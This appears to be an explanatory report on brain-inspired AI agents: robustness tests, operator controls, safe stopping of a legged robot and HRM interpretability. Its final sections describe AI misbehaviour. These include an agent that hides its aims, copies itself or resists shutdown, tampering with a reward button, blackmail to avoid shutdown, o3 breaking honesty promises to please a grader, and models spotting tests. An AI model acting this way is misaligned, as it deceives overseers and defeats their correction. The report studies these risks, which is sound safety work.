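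The fly model, the larger control and the pruned network all did well with flicker, fog, noise and shaky video. The larger control was more robust than the fly model in almost every test, and the fly model did worst of the three under every adversarial attack. However, the fly model needed about 147,000 times less computation than the largest conventional motion estimator in the study, and the pruned network needed slightly less still. Sparse wiring therefore explains the reduction at least as well as the fly's particular wiring does.

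The comparison has two weaknesses. The team trained only one network of each kind. Also, although the networks were matched for number of connections, the pruned network had about 1.5 million adjustable parameters and the fly model had 734, because many of the fly model's connections share their values.

### Blocked gradients and simple smoothing

An attacker who knows a network's weights usually uses backpropagation to find the most damaging change to an image. If the resulting gradient is near zero, the attack fails, but the network may be no more robust. This is called gradient masking, and *Attacking the Spike* (2022) explains that spiking networks are at risk of it because attackers have to use surrogate gradients.

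The surrogate from the earlier discussion of spiking neurons shows how this happens. For a neuron at half its threshold, raising the steepness k from 10 to 100 cuts the derivative from 0.028 to 0.0004. The network behaves exactly the same, but an attacker who uses the steeper curve gets a signal about 70 times weaker, and the weakening compounds from layer to layer.

*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking a network with the same surrogate gradient that trained it can make the network look more robust than it is, and recommends trying several surrogates. A tester should also use gradient-free attacks and adversarial images made for other networks. If a gradient-free attack does more damage than a gradient-based one, the gradients are probably misleading. Accuracy should also collapse as the permitted change to the image grows, since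 an attacker with no limit could replace the whole picture.

Using spikes does little by itself to protect a network from adversarial attacks. An undefended spiking network in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) was only 5.92% accurate under a simple gradient attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients* (2024) had already found that spiking networks tolerate large random changes to their input but are vulnerable to small adversarial ones.

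Smoothing can explain that pattern. Suppose a neuron keeps 90% of its old value at each step and adds 10% of the new input. Independent noise shrinks to

√(0.1 / 1.9) ≈ 23%

of its original size. An adversarial pattern painted on an object is the same in every frame, so smoothing doesn't remove it. Smoothing also delays real changes. At 50 steps a second, a sudden obstacle has only 65% of its full effect after 200 milliseconds.

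Engineers can also make a network more robust without copying a neuron. Garcia-Duran and colleagues gave an ordinary convolutional network 5 or 10 video frames instead of 2, and it became more robust to all the common corruptions. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) reports that adding noise and a smoothing filter gives convolutional networks adversarial robustness. A matched baseline for a leaky neuron should therefore include a filter with the same delay.

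### Spiking and continuous-time controllers

*SpikingNav* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent test of a spiking controller. A simulated robot had to find a named object indoors using camera images. The team replaced the vision network, the policy or both with spiking versions, then corrupted the images in seven ways, including blur, low light and a cracked lens.

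| System | Success, clean images | Success, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 31.1% | 8.5% |
| Spiking vision only | 30.7% | 9.6% |
| Spiking policy only | 31.0% | 10.2% |
| Both spiking | 34.1% | 13.7% |

The fully spiking system also had fewer parameters and needed less than a quarter of the computation per step. Its advantage disappeared when the corruption narrowed the field of view. In an easier task, where the robot was given the position of its goal, it did slightly worse than the conventional system on clean images and took less direct routes.

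The spiking vision network classified corrupted still images less accurately than the conventional one (31.3% against 34.4%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the navigation gain comes mainly from how the system handles information over time. That is plausible, but smoothing would produce the same pattern. The policy's actions also depend directly on each neuron's continuous voltage, which spikes only reset. Testing a version with the leak but no spikes would show whether the resets matter. The results also need a measure of variation between training runs. Even the best system failed about six times in seven when navigating with corrupted images.

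*LNN-Fly* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a continuous-time policy, a version of the closed-form liquid network, on a drone and reports better tolerance of slow and irregular control in simulation. The real drone completed all 20 indoor flights at several control rates, though a drone that failed on 14% of flights would still complete 20 in a row about 5% of the time. The team also trained the network with irregular timing, sensor noise and delayed actions, which may explain some of its tolerance. A fair test would again compare it with an LSTM that is trained the same way and receives the elapsed time.

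Conventional networks can also cope with badly timed input. In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026), an LSTM kept producing commands for a regular gait in a four-legged robot when its joint readings arrived 320 milliseconds later than usual. The same delay made the commands of a network without memory much weaker. Both networks received observations from the training environment, so their commands never affected later observations. A network that ignored its sensors would also have kept a perfect rhythm, but it could not have avoided obstacles.

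Studies of damage often compare controllers that differ in two ways at once. *Adaptive Wall-Following Control for Unmanned Ground Vehicles Using Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) halved a simulated vehicle's ability to turn and found that an adaptive spiking controller recovered faster than a standard controller that couldn't adapt. This shows that adapting helps, but a conventional adaptive controller might have done equally well.

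### Differences that ordinary benchmarks miss

A benchmark usually resets the agent before each trial and averages the scores. This hides much of what designers hope to get from a nervous system, which is behaviour that depends on the agent's condition and its past. The effects of condition and the effects of the past need separate tests.

| Difference | Test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | Same observation, with the battery at 90% and at 20% | Predicted from the design of agents with drives; no matched comparison |
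| Recent history | Same current image after two different pasts | Measured in the fly-vision model; no matched comparison for the illusion below |
| Experience | Same trial before and after practice, with and without plasticity | Measured adaptation; the share due to plasticity is unclear |
| Timing | Same observations at different intervals | Measured in drones, but training on varied timing accounts for some of it |

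Simulators are the best place to start because, as Wang-Chen and Ramdya point out, they allow "what if" experiments on any part of the agent. The shoebox team could save the complete state of a simulation and run it forward twice, changing only the battery reading between runs. If the robot heads for the dock in one run and continues working in the other, the battery reading caused the difference. The conventional baseline must receive the battery reading too. It may learn the same behaviour, in which case the borrowed drive has changed how the designer specified the goal but not what the robot does.

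For recent history, an illusion makes a good test. When a moving pattern switches between light and dark as it moves, people and flies perceive it moving backwards. The reason is a simple calculation that compares two neighbouring points, i and j, over a short delay:

motion = (earlier i × current j) − (earlier j × current i)

If a bright spot, with value 1, moves from i to j, the result is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1, which means motion towards j. If the spot turns dark on the way, its value at j is −1 and the result is −1, which means motion towards i. When Garcia-Duran and colleagues flipped an approaching object's contrast in this way, the fly model briefly stopped predicting a collision. They also designed, without using the network, still textures that reversed this calculation, and the model's estimated probability of a collision fell to about 0.3. So the fly model shares a specific weakness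 with real flies, which an average accuracy score would not reveal. Any network that compares neighbouring points in this way might share it.

To test for learning, the team has to separate the effects of changed weights from those of temporary activity. After the robot practises on gravel, the team can clear its short-term memory but keep its weights. If the improvement remains, the robot has learned something; otherwise, it was only responding to what had just happened. As a control, a copy with frozen weights should go through the same practice.

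*Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Complex Animal-Inspired Robots* (2025) describes a robot whose connections kept changing under a Hebbian rule. It still walked at about 4 centimetres a second with half of its legs locked in place. That speed alone doesn't show what the changing connections contributed. Researchers could test this by freezing the connections just before the damage and comparing the robot's speed, ideally also against a fixed-weight controller with equal training.

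Timing tests should keep the observations the same and change only the gaps between them. Suppose a memory decays exponentially at a rate of 10 per second, so that 72% remains after a 33-millisecond step and 37% after a 100-millisecond step. A recurrent network that ignores elapsed time might keep 72% in both cases, so its memory would fade three times too slowly when the control rate dropped from 30 to 10 steps a second. The team can run the agent at 30, 20 and 10 steps a second, then vary the gaps at random around the same average.

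*Time Is All It Takes* (2026) describes attacks on spiking networks that work by moving individual spikes in time, so these networks need a finer version of this test. A builder can shuffle the spikes within each 20-millisecond window while keeping each neuron's spike count the same. If the robot walks just as well afterwards, precise timing isn't helping it walk.

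## Inspecting, adjusting and stopping the agent

A feature borrowed from a nervous system can improve an agent's scores and still leave the operator with little control over the agent. A team can measure control by answering four questions.

| Question | What the team measures |
|---|---|
| Can an operator predict the agent's next action? | How often the operator's written forecast is right in unfamiliar situations |
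| Can an operator change its goal? | Time until the behaviour changes, and how often the old behaviour returns |
| Can an operator limit its learning? | Largest change in its outputs on a fixed set of inputs after a day of use |
| Can an operator stop it safely? | Share of stops, started at random moments, that leave it still and undamaged |

An agent that is easy to predict may still be unable to stop when it needs to. For example, a robot that always walks straight ahead is predictable, but it would fall down a staircase in its path.

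### Five controls and their side effects

A brain-like design may offer the controls below, although engineers can build most of them into a conventional agent too.

| Control | What the operator changes | Likely side effect | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message between modules | Its content, such as the bit that reports a caught foot | Every module that receives the message may respond | Send the bit without any contact and record all the joints |
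| Setpoint | A target, such as battery charge | Other decisions based on the same drive shift | Simulate whole days with the old and new targets |
| Neuromodulatory gain | One number that scales the activity of many units | Feedback loops can run away | Raise it in small steps and record activity |
| Command to a lower controller | The requested speed or direction | Commands outside the training range give odd movements | Try the whole range, including zero |
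| Plasticity switch | The learning rate, set to zero | The agent stops adapting to wear | Compare all stored values before and after an hour of use |

Changing the setpoint can easily backfire, even though it looks like the simplest control. With a weight of 15 on its battery drive, the shoebox-sized robot recharged at about 36%. Suppose the operator lowers the setpoint from 100% to 80%, because batteries last longer if they aren't kept full. The drive depends on the distance to the setpoint, so the robot now waits until its charge falls to about 16%. Deep discharges also wear out batteries, so the change may shorten the battery's life overall.

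Gain can be worse because its effect may be far out of proportion to the change. Take a unit that feeds 80% of its output back to itself, and let the gain g multiply everything it receives. Its activity settles at

g × input / (1 − 0.8g)

With an input of 1, the activity settles at 5 at normal gain and at 30 when the gain is 20% higher. When the gain is 25% higher, the activity never settles.

Commands to a lower controller are easier to understand, but other signals may have the same effect. When researchers silenced both DNa02 steering neurons, flies still turned at their usual speed. An operator who sets a robot's turning command to zero should therefore check that it walks straight.

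A plasticity switch has to stop every process that stores experience. If an agent has fast and slow weights and only the fast ones are frozen, the slow ones keep moving towards them, so the agent's behaviour keeps changing even though its learning rate is zero.

Messages can arrive late, fail to arrive, or have the wrong content. *Communication in modular robotic motor control* (2026) tests two-module controllers with the link between the modules intact, delayed or removed. A team can run the same tests on its own robot before relying on messages for control.

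### What the two modules of HRM do

Inspecting, adjusting and stopping an agent are harder if the operator is wrong about what a part does. A designer may call a module "hippocampus" because of its place in a diagram, but training determines what the module stores. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), for example, the slow module is supposed to plan while the fast module works out the details.

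*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, checked this by interfering with the two modules' states while HRM solved Sudoku puzzles and mazes. The researchers set a state to zero, stopped it from updating, or replaced it with the state from a different puzzle. Without interference, HRM got about 80% of Sudoku cells right and found a valid path in about 93% of mazes. The table gives the change from these figures in percentage points.

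| Interference | Correct Sudoku cells | Valid maze paths |
|---|---|---|
| Slow state zero in every round | −19.3 | −32.5 |
| Fast state zero in every round | −19.3 | −8.5 |
| Slow state from another puzzle, fifth round | −60.6 | −0.8 |
| Fast state from another puzzle, fifth round | −2.3 | −43.2 |

When HRM solves a Sudoku, its slow state contains most of the emerging solution. When it received the slow state from another puzzle, its answer shifted towards that puzzle and overwrote some of the digits given in the original. In mazes, the fast state contains the path for most of the process, and the slow state matters mainly at the end. The same design divided the work differently for the two tasks, so the labels "slow planner" and "fast worker" would mislead an operator in at least one of them.

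The effect of interfering with the fast state also depends on how it is changed. In mazes, setting it to zero for a single round lowered the score by at most 4.5 points, while replacing it with the state from another maze lowered the score by at least 43 points from the fifth round onwards. This is probably because HRM can recompute a missing path from the maze, but continues from a wrong path if given one. An operator who tested only zeroing would therefore have underestimated the importance of the fast state.

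The choice of score can also hide damage. Zeroing HRM's slow state in every round ruined about a third of the maze paths but lowered the share of correct squares by only 0.8 percentage points, because most squares are walls or floor that HRM copies.

### Reading a state and changing it

The researchers also trained linear probes, which predict some fact about the task from a weighted sum of a network's activity. A probe on the slow state was 88% accurate at predicting whether a Sudoku cell broke the rule for its row. Another was 82.5% accurate at predicting whether a cell was correct. But about 82% of cells were correct, so a probe that always predicted "correct" would do almost as well unless the team balanced the examples.

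A probe also defines a direction w in the space of possible states, and the researchers removed that direction from the state z:

z ← z − (z · w)w

where w has length 1. This did no more damage than removing random directions. So a readable signal isn't necessarily a useful control. The result doesn't prove that HRM ignores the information, though, because each cell's state has 512 numbers and the same information could be present in several directions.

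The team then tried sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the Sudoku score by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. In a version of HRM trained with full backpropagation through time, the drops were 29.64 and 29.63 points.

The paper concludes that HRM's computation is spread across its whole state. A simpler possible explanation is that the autoencoder, which has to rewrite the state before HRM can continue, introduced errors that caused most of the damage in both cases. The important comparison is with an autoencoder that rewrites the state but removes no features. The researchers also ranked features by how active they were, which may be a poor guide to how much they matter.

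In puzzles that HRM solved, its slow state almost stopped changing by the end, while in puzzles that it failed, the state kept changing. A monitor could therefore help an operator by rejecting answers from an unsettled state. It wouldn't catch every error, because Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM sometimes settles on a wrong answer.

Ren and Liu also disagree with the ICML study about how HRM reaches a solution. The ICML study describes gradual refinement, but Ren and Liu saw the error in individual puzzles stay flat for many rounds and then drop suddenly to zero. Both can be true, because sudden drops at different times produce a smooth average. The pattern in individual puzzles is more useful for predicting the next answer.

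They also found that HRM could fail a Sudoku with a single empty cell. On very easy puzzles, it kept a correct solution only about 75% of the time, so an operator could not infer from its success on hard puzzles that it would succeed on easy ones. Its training set contained only very hard puzzles, and adding easier versions fixed the problem.

### Agents that reason in words

Conventional language models are much easier to inspect and adjust than brain-inspired agents. An operator can give one a new goal by writing a sentence, and can often read its reasoning before it acts. HRM accepts no written instructions, and all its reasoning stays in its two internal states. The small recurrent policies in most brain-inspired robots are no easier to read, although the car-steering network's 19 neurons are few enough to plot.

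However, written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to focus on explaining networks completely, but now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

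Some of these tools turn activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method in which one copy of a language model is trained to describe the model's activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

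This approach would be harder to use on HRM. Both parts of the tool start as copies of the model they explain, which works because that model can already write. HRM can't, so a builder would have to teach a separate language model to describe HRM's states.

Conventional networks may also be easier to interpret than researchers thought. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that most neurons in large language models have one main function. Researchers disagree about how much this will help, but nobody has reported anything similar for HRM.

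### Updating an agent that keeps learning

A test result applies only to the version that the team tested. If a robot passes 200 crossings on Monday and then learns all week, a different controller is walking around by Friday. Keeping each update small doesn't solve this, because 1,000 increases of 0.1% multiply a weight by

1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7

The limit should therefore apply to the total change since the last tested version. For the shoebox-sized robot, a workable procedure would be:

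1. **Bound the updates.** Freeze the tested policy and let learning add a correction of at most 5 degrees to each joint command. On a leg 10 centimetres long, a 5-degree correction at the hip moves the foot about 9 millimetres. That could still cause a fall, so the bound makes testing easier but doesn't replace it.
2. **Save complete versions.** Besides the weights, save the slow weights, short-term memory, eligibility traces, replay buffer and drive settings. Otherwise the team can't restore the agent that it tested.
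3. **Train a copy.** The tested version keeps controlling the robot while the copy learns from its recordings.
4. **Run regression tests.** The copy has to pass the old tests as well as the new ones, including familiar floors, changed setpoints and emergency stops. The team sets the pass marks beforehand.
5. **Release and roll back by rule.** Put the new version on one robot first, and restore the old version if the robot fails at least 5 of its first 20 crossings.

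If the true failure rate is still 10%, this rule triggers a needless rollback about 4% of the time. If the rate has risen to 30%, the rule detects the increase about 76% of the time. Using more crossings would catch more bad updates, but the robot would also fall more often before the team reacted.

Fixed tests lose their value over time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes using them to check whether known problems have returned in new language models, and warns that more capable models get better at recognising artificial situations. A shoebox-sized robot won't recognise a test, but if updates are always chosen using the same ten floors, the team will gradually select a controller that suits those floors. Some of the floors should therefore be new each time.

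After a rollback, the team should also check the replay buffer. If it still contains bad data from a loose foot sensor, the restored agent will learn the same mistake again.

A drawback of the procedure is that the robot can't adapt in the middle of a crossing, because it has to wait for tests. The height of the leg reflex can still change freely, as long as the team has tested its whole range.

### Reflexes that keep working when the planner fails

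Testing won't find every fault, so the robot also needs lower controllers that work without the upper ones. Rodney Brooks proposed an influential design, the subsumption architecture, in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching objects, the second makes it wander, and the third makes it explore. Brooks listed eight levels, ending with reasoning about how objects behave.

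Brooks built the lowest layer first, debugged it thoroughly and never changed it again. A higher layer can read data from a lower one and replace some of its signals, but the lower layer keeps running, so the robot still avoids walls if its exploring layer fails.

A crash can do more damage while the higher layer is replacing a signal, because the reflex may stay blocked. The leg processors could guard against this by ignoring any override that the central policy hasn't renewed within 100 milliseconds.

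Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024) point out in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* that engineers in many fields use similar layers. Typically, a slow layer chooses goals, a faster one plans a path and the fastest follows it. The planner sends the path down to the fastest layer, which sends back how far the robot is from that path. Operators can use this error too, because a growing error is an early sign that the layers are no longer compatible.

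The mathematics behind this explains why one good controller often isn't enough. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) uses a simple model with two layers, each with its own delay and precision. A position x changes with the correction u and a disturbance w:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Suppose gusts of wind push a robot sideways by up to 1 millimetre every 10 milliseconds. A planner that responds after 100 milliseconds lets up to 10 millimetres of error build up. A reflex that responds after 20 milliseconds lets up to 2 millimetres build up, plus perhaps another millimetre because its sensor is crude. But only the planner can see a bend in the path and prepare for it. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (2019) shows that combining such layers can make control both fast and accurate even when neither layer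 is both, and studies this with a simulated mountain-biking task.

With six legs, delays between the controllers matter as well. A method called system-level synthesis starts from the response the designer wants, instead of the rule that produces it. Let w contain the disturbances at every leg and u the commands to every leg. The designer chooses a set of tables Φ, one for each time step after a disturbance, that give the resulting commands:

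u(t) = Φ[1]w(t−1) + Φ[2]w(t−2) + …

*Communication Architecture Co-Design for Distributed Control via System Level Synthesis* (2026) represents a communication delay as a set of entries in the response that must be zero. If each leg can pass a message to its neighbour in 2 milliseconds, a bump at the front leg can't affect a leg three places away for 6 milliseconds. The computer searches for the best response that keeps those entries at zero. The designer can also require that the effects of a disturbance disappear within a fixed time or stay within a few neighbouring legs.

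Zador and colleagues see this as a way to make distributed controllers provably safe. The proof applies to a model of the robot, though, and the standard version assumes a linear model. A foot striking the floor is a sudden change that a linear model handles badly. Zador and colleagues also want the methods to become off-the-shelf tools, so for now a small robotics team would have to do much of the work itself.

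### Stopping a walking robot

An operator can stop a language model by ending its computation, but doing the same to a walking robot makes its legs go limp. On a level floor, the shoebox-sized robot would drop about 6 centimetres and may well survive.

On a ramp, cutting power could be much worse. Suppose the slope is 20 degrees and the robot has rubber feet but a smooth plastic belly with a friction coefficient of 0.25. When the legs give way, the robot lands on its belly and accelerates downhill at

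9.8 × (sin 20° − 0.25 × cos 20°) ≈ 1.05 m/s²

After one metre it is moving at about 1.4 metres per second, seven times its walking speed of 0.2.

A controlled halt keeps it on its feet. The stop signal goes straight to the leg processors, which ignore the central policy from then on. Raised legs come down within 120 milliseconds, and the robot then brakes to a standstill in another 100. It travels

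0.2 × 0.12 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.034 m

or about 3.4 centimetres. On a level floor it can then lower its belly and switch off the motors. On the ramp it has to keep standing, because lowering its belly would start the same slide. If standing takes 5 watts, a reserve of 1 watt-hour gives someone 12 minutes to fetch it. The robot should therefore never let its battery fall below that reserve, whatever its drives favour.

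The halt also has to override the reflex for caught feet. Otherwise, a foot that touches the ground early during its swing would lift again just when the robot needs it for support. If the agent is still learning, it shouldn't train on data from the stop, since it could learn to avoid situations in which people stop it. (The next section discusses such motives in more capable agents.)

Sometimes the operator should cut power anyway, for example when a leg is crushing someone's finger. The robot therefore needs a separate power switch that doesn't depend on its software. A timer should also cut the power if the robot is still walking one second after the stop signal, because by then the controlled halt has failed.

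To test the halt, the team could start it at ten different points in the walking cycle, on level ground and on ramps facing up, down and sideways. It should repeat each stop with the central policy working, crashed and sending random commands, which makes

10 × 4 × 3 = 120 stops

Even if all 120 succeed, the true failure rate under those conditions could be as high as about 2.5%. The team should repeat the tests after every update to the leg processors and whenever the robot gets new feet.

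## Whether brain-like motives make an agent safer

The shoebox-sized robot can do little to stop anyone from switching it off. A much more capable agent might be able to prevent this, so its safety would depend on its motives. Some researchers hope to make such agents safer by copying parts of the human brain, since humans have general intelligence and mostly cooperate. Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into learning and steering subsystems, thinks a brain-like agent would be dangerous unless somebody first solves an open problem about its rewards.

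### The hopeful case

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a research roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, doesn't claim that humans are safe. It points out that people wage war and favour their own group, and recommends copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and the ability to understand what others want. The original version evaluated seven proposals. (A revision adds an eighth, which would train AI on something like the series of challenges that evolution set for animals.)

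The roadmap distinguishes three safety problems. Robustness means coping with unexpected inputs, specification means getting the agent to do what its designers meant, and assurance means being able to check that it does.

| Proposal | Safety problem |
|---|---|
| Model an animal's senses using neural recordings, then copy what makes them robust | Robustness |
| Simulate a whole brain and body from recordings and behaviour | All three, by imitating a mind |
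| Simulate a brain from its wiring and cell physics | All three, by imitating a mind |
| Scale up explicit models of human reasoning | Assurance, and imitating a mind |
| Train AI partly on brain data | Specification and robustness |
| Work out the brain's loss and reward functions | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods to look inside AI | Assurance |

The main bottleneck is data. Models of sensory areas improve by a roughly constant amount each time the number of recorded neurons grows tenfold. The number that researchers can record at once with electrodes doubles every 5.2 years, so a tenfold increase takes

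5.2 × log₂ 10 ≈ 17 years

With imaging, which doubles every 1.6 years, it takes about five. AI is changing much faster than that.

Measurement noise is another obstacle. In the roadmap's simulations, matching a robust "teacher" network made a student network more robust only if the teacher's activity was measured with little noise. According to the roadmap, a weakness of most earlier studies of this kind is that they compared brain-trained networks with undefended ones instead of with the best conventional defences. Researchers also have too few recordings of how real neurons respond to adversarial images.

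Progress since 2024 has been uneven. The 2026 map of the fly's whole nervous system helps detailed simulation, and Eon's virtual fly connected a brain model to a body, although it used ready-made walking controllers. Training on human brain recordings made image networks more robust in well-controlled experiments, but the fly-vision model did worse under attack than its controls. Tools for looking inside AI have improved, though much of that work came from AI companies. Research on the brain's reward functions seems to have made the least progress, although it matters most for an agent's motives.

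### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns and plans as the brain does and could do anything people can. He revised his series on the subject in 2026 and summarised the changes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The agent learns a model of the world, uses it to plan, and prefers plans that its reward function has taught it to value.
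2. The learning algorithm doesn't supply kindness. If programmers set the reward of MuZero, a game-playing program, to zero everywhere, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice.
3. To do anything ambitious, such as building up a company, the agent has to care how the world turns out months or years later.
4. Most goals of that kind are easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to interfere. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.
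5. Programmers rarely write a reward that captures exactly what they want. Today they switch off a misbehaving agent and fix it. A good enough planner would expect this and prepare for it, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might hide its aims or copy itself elsewhere.
6. The agent keeps learning after release, so good habits from training can fade if its reward function doesn't support them.

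The reward function therefore has to be right before the agent becomes that capable, and nobody knows how to write one that would produce safe motives.

Byrnes doesn't think steps 3 and 4 make ruthlessness inevitable. People care about outcomes but also about how they act, such as whether they keep a promise, and human societies still developed science. A brain-like agent could perhaps have a similar mixture of motives, but someone would have to work out how to give it one. He also doubts that looking inside the agent would be enough, because it could have millions of learned concepts that keep changing, and a careless competitor wouldn't stop to study them.

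Step 6 is the most debatable. Byrnes suggests that, as a first approximation, designers should mostly ignore the effects of the agent's "childhood". He compares the agent to a child who grows up, moves to a distant city and adopts whatever behaviour works there. This probably goes too far. Suppose early training teaches an agent that lying is worth −1, when in the outside world it would earn +0.5. If the agent learns only from what it tries, it never lies, so it never discovers the higher reward. But a better planner could predict the +0.5 without trying it, so this protection would weaken as the agent became more capable.

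### Controlled goals or social instincts

Byrnes's series describes two routes to safe motives. The first is to control the agent's goals, for example so that it wants to do what its supervisor wants, or wants only to design a better solar cell. It is difficult to attach the motive to the right concept because the concepts in the agent's world model have no labels.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 when its supervisor presses an "approve" button. It has one learned unit for "the supervisor is satisfied" and another for "the button is down". During training the two are always active together, so a short-term predictor like the one that learned to recognise the charging dock gives each a weight of 0.5. Then the agent presses the button itself. Only the button unit is active, so the prediction is 0.5, but the reward is 1. After 20 presses the button's weight has risen to

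1 − 0.5 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.94

and the agent now mainly wants the button. Its behaviour in training gave no sign of this, because the supervisor pressed the button only when satisfied.

The other route is to copy the innate circuits that make people care about one another. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that organise parenting and social behaviour, but Byrnes notes that they have had equal success finding cells for aggression. A builder would have to understand these circuits well enough to copy some and leave out others. According to Byrnes, engineers don't yet have a theory of how human social instincts work.

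The food-sharing agents described earlier had a very simple social instinct that kept them alive much longer. But an agent like that is motivated to keep its partner's energy up, whatever the partner wants. If the partner wanted to go for a tiring walk, the agent could get a better score by blocking the door.

### What restrains people

Even a perfect copy of human social instincts wouldn't be enough to make an agent safe. Baldi and Segerie describe innate empathy as only the first of several layers that restrain people. The others include parents, moral principles, laws, people watching one another and, as a last resort, police and prisons. Together, these layers have not prevented wars and genocides. Baldi and Segerie see evolution's partial success as reason to hope that AI can do at least as well. But an agent with human instincts would still need the other layers, and some of those may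 work less well on AI.

Motives that are safe enough in people may not be safe enough in artificial agents, partly because agents can be copied. Suppose one person in 1,000 would seize power if given the chance. A town of 1,000 people then has about one such person, and 999 others who can stop them. Suppose a company also releases 1,000 copies of an agent whose design has a 0.1% chance of being power-seeking. There is a 99.9% chance that none of the copies is power-seeking, and a 0.1% chance that they all are. Police are much better prepared to handle one power-seeking person in a town than 1,000 power-seeking agents.

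Law enforcement also depends on people being roughly equal in strength. A few people can overpower almost any individual, and even a dictator needs others to obey. An agent that thinks much faster than people and can run thousands of copies of itself might not need anyone's cooperation, so fear of punishment would restrain it less.

A copied instinct might also go wrong without a human body or childhood. A circuit that responds to smiles and crying gets no input if the agent only meets people through text. Byrnes replies to doubts about embodiment that designers could add a virtual body and simulated hormones, and that lifelong quadriplegia didn't stop Christopher Nolan from becoming an acclaimed author. This is a good answer to whether intelligence needs a full body, but it doesn't show that an instinct would attach to the right things without a human childhood.

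The evidence on upbringing is mixed. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which people reward an agent for finishing a task only in some situations, while a sandbox rewards it every time. In the model, selection in the sandbox favours agents that always finish the task, whatever objectives their designers built in. More encouragingly, The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* describes language models that read documents explaining their intended values before seeing examples of good behaviour. In scenarios where a model might blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, one model's rate of harmful actions fell from 54% to 7%. The researchers haven't tested whether the improvement lasts through reinforcement learning.

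### Why bounded drives aren't enough

A homeostatic agent doesn't gain by eating forever, but it may still want resources to make sure that it stays at its setpoint. Suppose an agent wants its battery kept charged, and its power supply fails on 1% of days. Independent backup supplies change its chance of getting through a year without losing power:

| Supplies | Chance of a year without an outage |
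|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 2.6% |
| 2 | 0.9999³⁶⁵ ≈ 96.4% |
| 3 | 0.999999³⁶⁵ ≈ 99.96% |

The gain shrinks with each new supply but never reaches zero. If extra supplies had no downside for an agent, it would always have a reason to add another, and the same reason to stop people from unplugging it.

Penalizing the agent for using resources would help make it safer, and so would making it short-sighted. If it discounts future reward by 10% a minute, a reward an hour away keeps only about 0.2% of its value, so the agent has little reason to build a spare power station. Such an agent would also be bad at long projects, and Byrnes expects companies to prefer agents that can do them.

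### Reward-seeking in conventional models

Byrnes thinks large language models are a poor guide to brain-like agents. He argues that their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating people, which helps them follow instructions sensibly but keeps them from figuring out much that people haven't. His argument is harder to maintain now that AI has already automated maths, as Christiano (2026) puts it in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Either imitation goes further than Byrnes thinks, or much of the models' ability now comes from reinforcement learning. If it comes from reinforcement learning, conventional models may have some of the same problems with motives as brain-like agents.

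Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for one such problem. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers. A model whose goal is a high score and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the team trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented memos, articles and other documents, thousands in all. In one set, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred the opposite. In the other set, the two styles were swapped. A model whose goal is to serve users should follow the users' preference in both cases, and a reward-seeker should follow the grader's.

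The team first tried this on models trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The team then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The model could finish one task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

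| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader wants task finished | Broke promise: grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version. In the late version it multiplied them by

(0.87 / 0.13) / (0.09 / 0.91) ≈ 68

In the coding-style tests, comparisons that left out the grader changed relatively little. This counts against the explanation that the late version was simply better at absorbing documents, which should also have made it more sensitive to the preferences of users and leadership.

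The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any of the documents. The documents therefore made a dishonest model behave honestly when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, rather than making an honest model dishonest. This is not very reassuring, because the model could stop behaving well if it stopped believing that. But o3 is an old model, the team tested only coding environments, and the version that OpenAI released had gone through safety training.

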